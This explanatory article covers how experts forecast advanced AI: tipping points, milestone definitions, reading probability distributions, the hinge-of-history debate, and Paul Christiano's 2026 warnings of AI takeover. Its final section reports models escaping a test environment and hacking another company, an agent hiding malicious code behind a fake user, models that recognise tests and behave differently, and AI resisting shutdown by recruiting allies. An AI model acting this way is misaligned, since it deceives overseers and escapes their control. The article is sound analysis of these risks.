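# Tipping Points and Uncertainty in the Future of Advanced AI: How Experts Reason About What Comes Next

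## What is being predicted, and the terms used

A tipping point in artificial intelligence (AI) would be a threshold past which AI progress feeds on itself, because AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. Many researchers and company leaders think the world is near such a threshold, and that what happens around it will shape the long-term future. Others expect AI to bring great change, but gradually enough for people to adjust. The dates in the more aggressive forecasts are now very near. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI capable of taking over AI research would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed the work.

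A prediction about advanced AI has a milestone, a date, a probability and a condition, and readers can misread any of them. Public disagreement about AI is partly real and partly the result of people using one word for two different events.

### Tipping points, critical junctures and points of no return

The most careful definitions of a tipping point come from climate research. Global Tipping Points (2023), an assessment of such changes in nature and society, places the tipping point where "change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold", with large effects that are often abrupt and often irreversible. This leaves room for tipping points that are slow or that people can undo. The small push that carries the system over the threshold is the trigger. The change that follows, such as the Greenland ice sheet giving way to largely ice-free land, is distinct from both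 the trigger and the tipping point. Tipping is usually hard to reverse, but anyone who claims this about a particular case still has to show it.

A system tips when reinforcing feedback, which pushes it further in the direction it is moving, overcomes balancing feedback, which pushes it back towards where it was. *Positive Tipping Points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) compares the system to a ball resting in a valley, which stays there until the reinforcing forces are strong enough to carry it over the ridge and then rolls into the next valley by itself. The paper's example is the Norwegian car market, which tipped towards electric cars around 2012. Subsidies and access to carpool lanes started the shift. After that, more manufacturing made batteries better and cheaper, more drivers gave companies a reason to build charging stations, and people saw their neighbours driving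 electric cars. Such change eventually slows down, and the new charging networks and industry lobbies then hold the new state in place.

For AI, the reinforcing feedback would be AI that improves AI. The balancing factors include the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited supply of computing power for experiments. Even among people who expect the loop to start, it is an open question which effect would be stronger. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) range from a jump to superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until more computing power becomes available.

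A system has passed a tipping point when its own output keeps the process going. Fast growth alone is not enough. If an industry doubles its output every year because investors double their spending every year, the doubling ends when investors stop. In the most dramatic version for AI, each doubling also takes less time than the last. The first might take twelve months, the next nine, and the next under seven, whereas in ordinary exponential growth each would take twelve.

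A critical juncture is different from a tipping point, although writers on AI often treat them as the same. The term comes from political science, where it means a short period in which people's choices have unusually large and lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, add that "short" is relative to how long the consequences last. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. They also explicitly reject the idea that a tipping point is a critical juncture. When a cause builds up slowly until it crosses a threshold, the outcome becomes steadily more likely, and there may be no moment when anyone's choices matter much more than usual.

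Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate the contrast with the choice of which side of the road to drive on. The economist Brian Arthur had described tipping on an imaginary island where drivers choose freely, chance puts one side slightly ahead, and everyone else follows. They point out that the real history had much more to do with political decisions. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Capoccia and Kelemen also conclude that a period can be critical for one institution and not for another, so anyone who calls the present a critical juncture should specify what it is critical for. They add that a critical juncture need not end in change, because it is just as critical if people had a real chance to alter course and kept the old arrangement. Evidence of accelerating AI progress therefore does not by itself establish that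 decisions made now matter more than decisions made at other times.

The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, whether or not anyone notices. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the AI 2027 scenario, argued in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover* that people trying to reduce the risks of AI should focus on the date they lose the ability to do so. This could come years before any machine visibly runs anything. In one of his examples, the makers of a superhuman system still control it, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and rivals are about to release their own systems. In another, quite limited AI systems earn so much money that political resistance blocks every attempt to slow down. In a third, persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that no government will take the danger seriously.

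Kokotajlo allowed that influence might decline over several years instead of ending on one day. The date of a point of no return also depends on who is acting and with what tools, so a forecast of it means little unless the forecaster specifies whom it applies to. For example, a scientist whose safety method needs five years of work runs out of time sooner than a government that can order a data centre to shut down.

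### The milestones that forecasters date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known milestone and the most vaguely defined. It roughly means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but definitions differ enough to move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

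*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits human cognition into ten abilities that psychologists already test in people and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which is why the paper calls their profile "jagged". The scores are now dated, but the method shows how a system can do very well in some fields and still fail a test of breadth.

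*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the yardstick on the ground that human cognition is not general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more narrowly that Hendrycks and colleagues never settle whether performance in response to a person's prompts is enough. This gap is serious because much practical worry about AI concerns systems that act on their own.

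The AI Futures Project gets around the word by dating narrower milestones, which recur throughout the debate.

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose the AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI |
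| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI equals or beats the top human experts on almost every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The step from AC to SAR depends on what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The group's 2025 model defines superintelligence more exactly, requiring the AI's lead over the best humans to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. When members of the group give dates for "AGI", they mean TED-AI. That is a far higher bar than matching a well-educated adult, so the two camps mean different things by "AGI by 2030".

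Small changes to a definition can also shift a forecast. Ajeya Cotra estimates in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. Cotra's own scale asks what would happen to a field if all its humans, or all its machines, disappeared. Farming, for example, would produce nothing without humans, however good the tractors. A field reaches "adequacy" when the machines could make some progress alone, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. The Automated Coder is a parity milestone for coding on this scale, so human engineers could still be useful when it arrives.

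In early December 2026, the leading AI systems were agents that could work on software for long stretches, start other agents and instruct them. In April, staff at the AI company Anthropic had estimated in an internal survey that AI made their coding about four times as fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, think employees probably overestimate the effect. By early November, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Humans still contributed to the research. Earlier in the year, Cotra had judged that agents left entirely alone would get stuck within weeks, but said it would not be very surprising to learn that they had already reached adequacy, the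 point where they can keep research going without humans.

### What "when" can mean

Even when people agree on a milestone, the question "when will it happen?" has several answers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people assign dates to when they discuss AI timelines. Four of the distinctions between these events matter most.

A forecast date usually means the date when some company first has a system that meets the definition, perhaps only inside its own offices. Effects in the physical world can come much later, because somebody has to build factories, robots and power plants. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps two years after that. But about AI that could sustain itself without people, Cotra says only "more likely than not within 10 years" in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

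The other two meanings concern control: the point of no return, and the day everyone can see that AI systems are in charge. If Kokotajlo's examples are right, the first may come years before the second, so a person who waits for the visible event may be too late to change the outcome. Humans could also lose control of the outcome before AI has done much in the physical world, or AI could transform the economy while people keep control throughout.

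Mowshowitz's estimates for 2027 differ widely depending on the event being predicted. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving that year somewhat below 50%, and considers passing the full point of no return in the same year unlikely but realistically possible. A headline that gave either estimate as the chance of "AI arriving in 2027" would mislead readers.

### How to read a forecast

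A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Careful forecasters spread their credence about a milestone's date over many years, which gives a probability distribution, and then quote a few points on it. The 10th percentile is the date by which they think there is a 10% chance that the milestone has arrived. The 50th percentile, or median, and the 90th percentile are the dates by which they think that chance is 50% and 90%.

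In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published three such distributions for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates are a few months old and the forecasters have since moved to earlier ones, but the shape of the distribution is typical. Lifland's 10th percentile is less than three years before the median, and the 90th is more than forty years after it. Statisticians call this a long right tail. It occurs because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than now, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades.

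A long right tail also makes the median later than the most likely year, or mode. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

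The best-known forecast in the field, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), tells a month-by-month story in which superhuman AI emerges in 2027. That was the team's most likely year when they published it in April 2025, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than most of what the team expected.

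Many readers still took the title as a firm prediction. When the group published a new model, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the earlier most likely year with the new model's central date and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median had moved roughly two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 makes the shift look a year longer.

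A conditional forecast holds only if a stated assumption is true, and the most dramatic forecasts of 2026 are conditional. Lifland and colleagues, for example, gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance that the assumption fails. A forecaster might see a 60% chance that a milestone arrives in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. That forecaster can truthfully say both that the milestone is likely in 2027 at the current pace and that it will probably not arrive in 2027.

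All this arithmetic treats the future as ordinary risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can give them reasonably reliable probabilities, as insurers do with house fires. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AI forecasting involves a good deal of deep uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same group, share evidence and build the same model, but their 90th percentiles for one milestone were forty years apart.

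## The argument that this period matters more than others

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He had already claimed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In his view, new technology lets people destroy themselves while they still live on a single planet, but if they survive this "most dangerous and decisive period", their descendants could spread through the galaxy. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit's books assert this without arguing for it. Other writers have since supplied arguments.

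### The case in premises

The argument needs four premises, though nobody states it in quite this form:

1. The human future could be enormously long and populous, lasting perhaps billions of years.
2. Technology that exists now, or will exist soon, could end that future or fix its course.
3. This situation is temporary, so later generations will have much less left to decide.
4. People alive now understand enough to change the outcome.

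If all four are true, effort spent on the long-term future does more good now than at almost any other time.

MacAskill distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the "time of perils" version, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, people have the power to kill everyone but not yet the wisdom to handle it, and the danger will fall once they gain that wisdom or spread to other planets. In the "value lock-in" version, associated with the AI theorists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, some technology (they have in mind superintelligent AI) will let whoever controls it impose their values on the rest of history.

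*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is a book-length defence of the time of perils. Ord holds that nuclear weapons made humanity a greater risk to its own survival than nature for the first time. He estimates the natural risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, at one in 10,000 per century, and the total risk by 2100 at one in six. By these estimates, people are well over a thousand times as dangerous to themselves as asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases are. Almost two-thirds of the total risk comes from superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. The estimates are Ord's considered judgments, and there is no record of other civilisations to check them against.

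Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applies the idea to this century in *The Most Important Century*. He sees a good chance that technology developed this century, most likely AI, will end the period in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events. Whatever replaces them could then build very stable civilisations across the galaxy. He thinks it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but considers the century important because of the range of possible outcomes and the chance to affect them.

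### Why present growth must be a brief phase

Part of Karnofsky's case needs no assumptions about AI. In *This Can't Go On*, he starts with an economy that grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries, and so doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be 1.02^8,200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its original size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

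The result barely depends on the exact inputs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier version by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy doubles every fifteen years and grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500 years.

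One objection is that economic value can grow without using more material, because people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky discusses this objection in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already conceded in the original essay that such an economy is imaginable, but only if human life changed far more than it has in all of history so far. Either way, the last two centuries are not a normal state that can continue indefinitely.

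Karnofsky sees three ways for the phase to end. Growth could fade into stagnation, end in a catastrophe, or speed up until it hits physical limits. A speed-up would continue a trend of accelerating growth that goes back thousands of years. The researcher David Roodman fitted a curve to that history, and it reached infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this as a sign that growth might become as fast as physics allows, but he acknowledges a dispute over whether Roodman fitted the right kind of curve.

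The arithmetic implies that at most about 82 centuries can have growth like today's, barring long periods of decline in between. If civilisation lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, the present is very unusual. But the next eighty centuries could be just as unusual, so the arithmetic gives no reason to rank this century above the next one, as the title "most important century" does.

### MacAskill's challenge

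MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument that we live at the hinge of history, but he still thinks the claim is probably false. Much depends on his definition of influence, which is the good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at a given time. Saving money and recruiting more altruists do not count as direct spending. The definition is meant to help people who care about the distant future decide whether to act now or save for their successors. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it today makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

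Influence in this sense requires knowing about an opportunity to shape the future, but not acting on it. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to shape the entire human future, but who could not have known it, had little influence. Somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they did nothing.

MacAskill then asks how likely it is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, if civilisation goes on to have an astronomical number of people. He sets the prior, the probability assigned before looking at the specific evidence, by treating each of us as a random member of the whole population. A random person in a country of 66.4 million has a 1,000 in 66.4 million chance of being one of its thousand strongest people. By the same rule, if a hundred trillion people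 are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, the chance is one in a million trillion.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a prior:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that barely reaches statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. Multiplying odds of one in a hundred million by 100 gives one in a million. Reaching a 10% probability would take a ratio of around ten million. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be millions of times stronger than a decent clinical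 trial.

False alarms limit how high the ratio can be. Suppose that people at the true hinge of history were certain to find convincing evidence of it, and that one in a hundred other generations mistakenly found equally convincing evidence. The ratio would then be 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, no matter how persuasive the arguments seemed to the people making them. A ratio of ten million would require a way of reasoning that misleads only one generation in ten million.

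MacAskill calls the claim that we live at the most important moment in history "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, yet people are right to believe the order they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that their own time matters most should first suspect their reasoning. MacAskill expects bias because present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and because people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to overstate the danger.

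A separate argument, based on the historical trend, is that people in later centuries should be more influential than people today if knowledge keeps growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to human survival and accepted slavery as natural. MacAskill thinks that person would have done better to pass their money on to us. Influence has grown since then mainly because scientific and moral knowledge has grown.

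### How the answer turns on the prior

MacAskill's prior leaves out how early in history we seem to be. If a civilisation will last ten million centuries, the prior for any one century being the most influential is one in ten million. MacAskill allows that even a 10% chance of the most influential time falling in a period of fast growth would give at least a 10% chance that it falls within our own 10,000 years or so. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that makes one in a thousand for this century. Living during rapid growth therefore raises the probability ten-thousandfold, without any theory about AI. Decisive evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100, would then raise it to about 9%.

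MacAskill accepts that such facts should change people's views substantially. We also live on one planet, where a single disaster can reach everyone and anyone's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in an interstellar civilisation. But MacAskill thinks people may stay close to Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. People in many later centuries would then have the same advantages and more knowledge.

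Ord wanted the prior itself to favor early centuries. An event that can happen only once, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, is more likely to happen in an early century than a late one, because it can happen in the late century only if it has not happened already. If the chance is a constant 1% per century, the event has a 1% chance of happening in the first century and about a 0.37% chance in the hundredth. Since nobody knows the true rate, Ord proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical starting point for an unknown probability. After n centuries without the event, this prior gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) that it will happen in the next century.

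The weakness of this proposal is that its result depends on when the count starts. Starting with farming, about 100 centuries ago, gives this century a chance of about one in 200. Starting with our species, roughly 3,000 centuries ago, gives one in 6,000, and starting three centuries ago gives one in eight. MacAskill raises this problem and adds that the earliest people, using this method, would have concluded that the hinge was probably in their own time or soon after. The method gives the first century a probability of one half. He prefers to treat the reasons for expecting influence to come early as evidence, to be weighed separately.

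In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen challenges the low prior on different grounds. Mogensen points out that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars, whereas in Parfit's version survival is in doubt. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would already know that humanity would survive.

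When the size of the future is uncertain, the prior should be the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes N, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average N. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case, the million most influential people are one in 7,700 of those remaining, so the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The effect is even stronger if we count centuries instead of people. If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential one left, because if it is the last, it is the only one left.

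The table applies the same decisive evidence to each of these priors. The hinge claim varies slightly between rows to fit the starting assumptions.

| Starting assumption | Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 100 | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 11 million |
| Most influential of ten million centuries | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 million |
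| 10% chance that the hinge falls in a growth phase of 100 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 111 |
| One-off event, Jeffreys prior, counting from the start of farming | about 1 in 200 | 33% | 22 |
| 10% chance that this is the last century | 10% or more | 92% or more | 1 |

A defender of MacAskill can reply that the prior in the last row is high because of futures in which humanity soon dies out, while the people making the hinge claim care about the long futures. This reply works only for disasters that nobody could have prevented, because MacAskill defines influence by what people could do, and by that definition a generation that could have prevented extinction but failed to was enormously influential. Mogensen's correction is therefore sound for Parfit's claim, but the 10% chance of extinction is an assumption, and a reader who thinks extinction this century is very unlikely gets a much lower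 prior.

Mogensen also objects to the argument from rising influence. If past people were less influential than we are, we are already the most influential generation so far, out of at least 100 billion people who have ever lived. By MacAskill's own rule for priors, that should have seemed very unlikely. The argument also makes the wrong comparison. Somebody deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare the value of spending with the value of saving, and if both have risen equally over the centuries, the rise in the value of spending is no reason to wait. Mogensen adds that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes spending from saving. Changing a society's values seems to count as direct spending, while recruiting altruists counts as investment.

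### Why danger now is not enough

The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can make preventing extinction less valuable rather than more. Suppose that every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer than that. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. The gain is no larger when the risk is high, because people who survive this century face the same high risk in the next.

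Thorstad argues that, given the high estimate of present risk, preventing extinction is astronomically valuable only if the danger will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad's model with a time of perils keeps the 20% risk for a limited number of centuries. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth in this model, measured in centuries of present human life.

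| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The figures fall as the dangerous period gets longer because the benefit arrives only if humanity survives the whole period. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to do everything possible to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

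Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety and finds none strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. But a world government would have only twenty times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as many as India or China. This could make safety a much higher priority, but Thorstad thinks risk has to fall by far more than this would achieve.

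Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model offers a more precise mechanism. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments but objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas Ord and others fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers of its own, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but countries have little incentive to do so when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people.

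Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's figures natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth. The distances between stars might give real protection, but only after many thousands of years.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth possibility, that AI itself ends the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most for the AI version of the hinge argument. It makes the time of perils depend on value lock-in, because lasting safety would require an arrangement that nobody could later undo. Karnofsky's claim about very stable civilisations is of this kind, and it needs its own evidence.

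Thorstad questions only whether preventing extinction is astronomically valuable because of the distant future. He allows that some efforts to prevent it may be justified by their benefits to people alive today.

### Earlier generations who thought the same

The present can look uniquely important to the people living in it, even when it is not. MacAskill's example is the statesman Li Si, who in the third century BC urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right. Qin did unify China, and although the dynasty soon fell, later rulers repeatedly rebuilt a unified empire over the next two thousand years. It was a critical juncture for China, but much less of one for humanity as a whole.

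Other claims were less accurate. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of people that Christ would return in the 1840s, but the last date his followers set, 22 October 1844, passed without incident. John Adams, later the second US president, believed that the institutions Americans were then creating would last for thousands of years, and that if they began wrong, only an accident could put them right. The country began with slavery but abolished it within a century, through war and a constitutional amendment. Adams was right that founding a state has lasting effects, but he exaggerated how hard mistakes would be to correct.

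People have also made the opposite error of failing to see that their time was special. Isaac Newton lived through the scientific revolution, but he took the recent date of inventions such as printing as a sign that humanity was young, and apparently did not conclude that his own age was exceptional. A count of people who wrongly thought their time was special would leave out such cases.

The claim that 1945 opened a period of unusual danger is much harder to dismiss. No earlier generation had weapons that could plausibly destroy civilisation within days, so those who raised the alarm were pointing to a physical change in the world. Eight decades without a nuclear war do not prove them wrong, because even if Ord's estimate of one in six were exactly right for every century, most centuries would pass without a catastrophe.

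Survivorship makes the record even harder to interpret. Suppose there were ten past alarms, each with a real 10% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%, and any survivors would look back on ten apparent false alarms. People in a world where all ten dangers were imaginary would see the same record. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the harmless world by a ratio of 1 to 0.35, or slightly under three to one. Some philosophers would say it favours neither world, because nobody can observe their own extinction. That objection applies only to predictions of extinction. Failed predictions of a new age, a final revolution or an everlasting empire count in full, because people would have been alive to see the outcome either way.

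The surviving quotations are a biased sample too. Historians remember Li Si because Qin won, and people who thought they lived in ordinary times had little reason to write it down. A handful of famous remarks is therefore not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. The examples do show that feeling you live at a decisive moment is weak evidence that you do, since people have felt this way in many periods. Fast economic growth and nuclear weapons are better evidence because earlier periods lacked them.

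The record also distinguishes less sharply between MacAskill's view and Parfit's than it first seems to. MacAskill believes that people today have more influence than people did in 1600, 1920 or 1970. If influence has been rising in this way, many past generations would have been right to think themselves the most influential so far, and wrong only if they expected no later generation to surpass them. Similarly, someone in 1946 could have been right that humanity had entered its most dangerous period without having any reason to think 1946 itself more dangerous than 1962 or 2026.

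## What AI leaders and researchers now claim, and what critics answer

The warnings of 2026 are more specific than most earlier ones. Several people who build AI have named an event and given a date or a probability for it, and some have asked their own industry to slow down.

Paul Christiano has made the most detailed claims. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human ratings and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026).

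### Christiano's forecast

In November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon after. His definition does not require this, and he thinks a takeover without deaths would still end human self-determination. The definition describes the end state, so the point of no return could come earlier.

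Christiano put the risk of AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" over three years if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He hopes the true risk is lower because governments will step in. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) describes the condition as AI laboratories failing to take proactive steps.

A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, which Patel's summary describes as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

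These figures are Christiano's rough personal judgments. At full speed, he puts the chance of a takeover within the year at more than 10% and the chance of superintelligence at about 33%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the year more than 30% of the time.

Press reports have blurred the conditions on these estimates. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, applies the coin toss to "the next year or so", although Christiano gave it for three years and for the fastest possible development. Wilkins also quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment stops people from living normally. This can be consistent with the 10% chance of a takeover, because the 20% includes collateral damage.

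### From automated research to loss of control

Christiano's argument starts with a feedback loop in which AI improves AI as companies automate more of their own research. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's scenario, in which AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to being "superhuman" in just a few months. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his mind about the timing because of METR's finding on the speed of progress at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month.

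In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers want a system that does the task, but they may get one that aims for a high score instead. The two usually behave the same way, except when cheating would score higher than honest work or when people might interfere. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), summarised Christiano's September statement on this point. He wrote that theorists had long thought such training might lead AI agents to undermine human control, gather power and resources, and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents showed the possibility was no longer only theoretical.

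One of those incidents became public in July. ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that two models OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for models and data that would help them complete the test. Christiano's own example in Toronto was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts how an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a site where programmers share software. When the human maintaining the project got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable.

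Christiano doubts that testing will catch such behaviour as reliably as developers would normally hope. He argues that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong.

If they did notice, they would have to stop, and Christiano thinks they might be unable to. A company that delays a dangerous system still has it, and somebody could steal it, or the methods for building it, and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's computer systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the US decides further development is unsafe after an adversary has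 already obtained the technology. AI companies face the same problem with one another, since each can say that if it stops, someone else will continue.

An AI system working against its developers could make a shutdown even harder by recruiting human allies and playing opposing groups off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power.

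Christiano concludes that companies should stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first. He thinks this would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in Toronto. He admits that few people share this view.

The near dates depend most on the first step, automated research. Christiano calls it his main worry for the very short term, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If AI only made research steadily faster over a decade, a one in three chance of superintelligence within twelve months would make no sense. The training and security problems would remain, but people would have years to work on them. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

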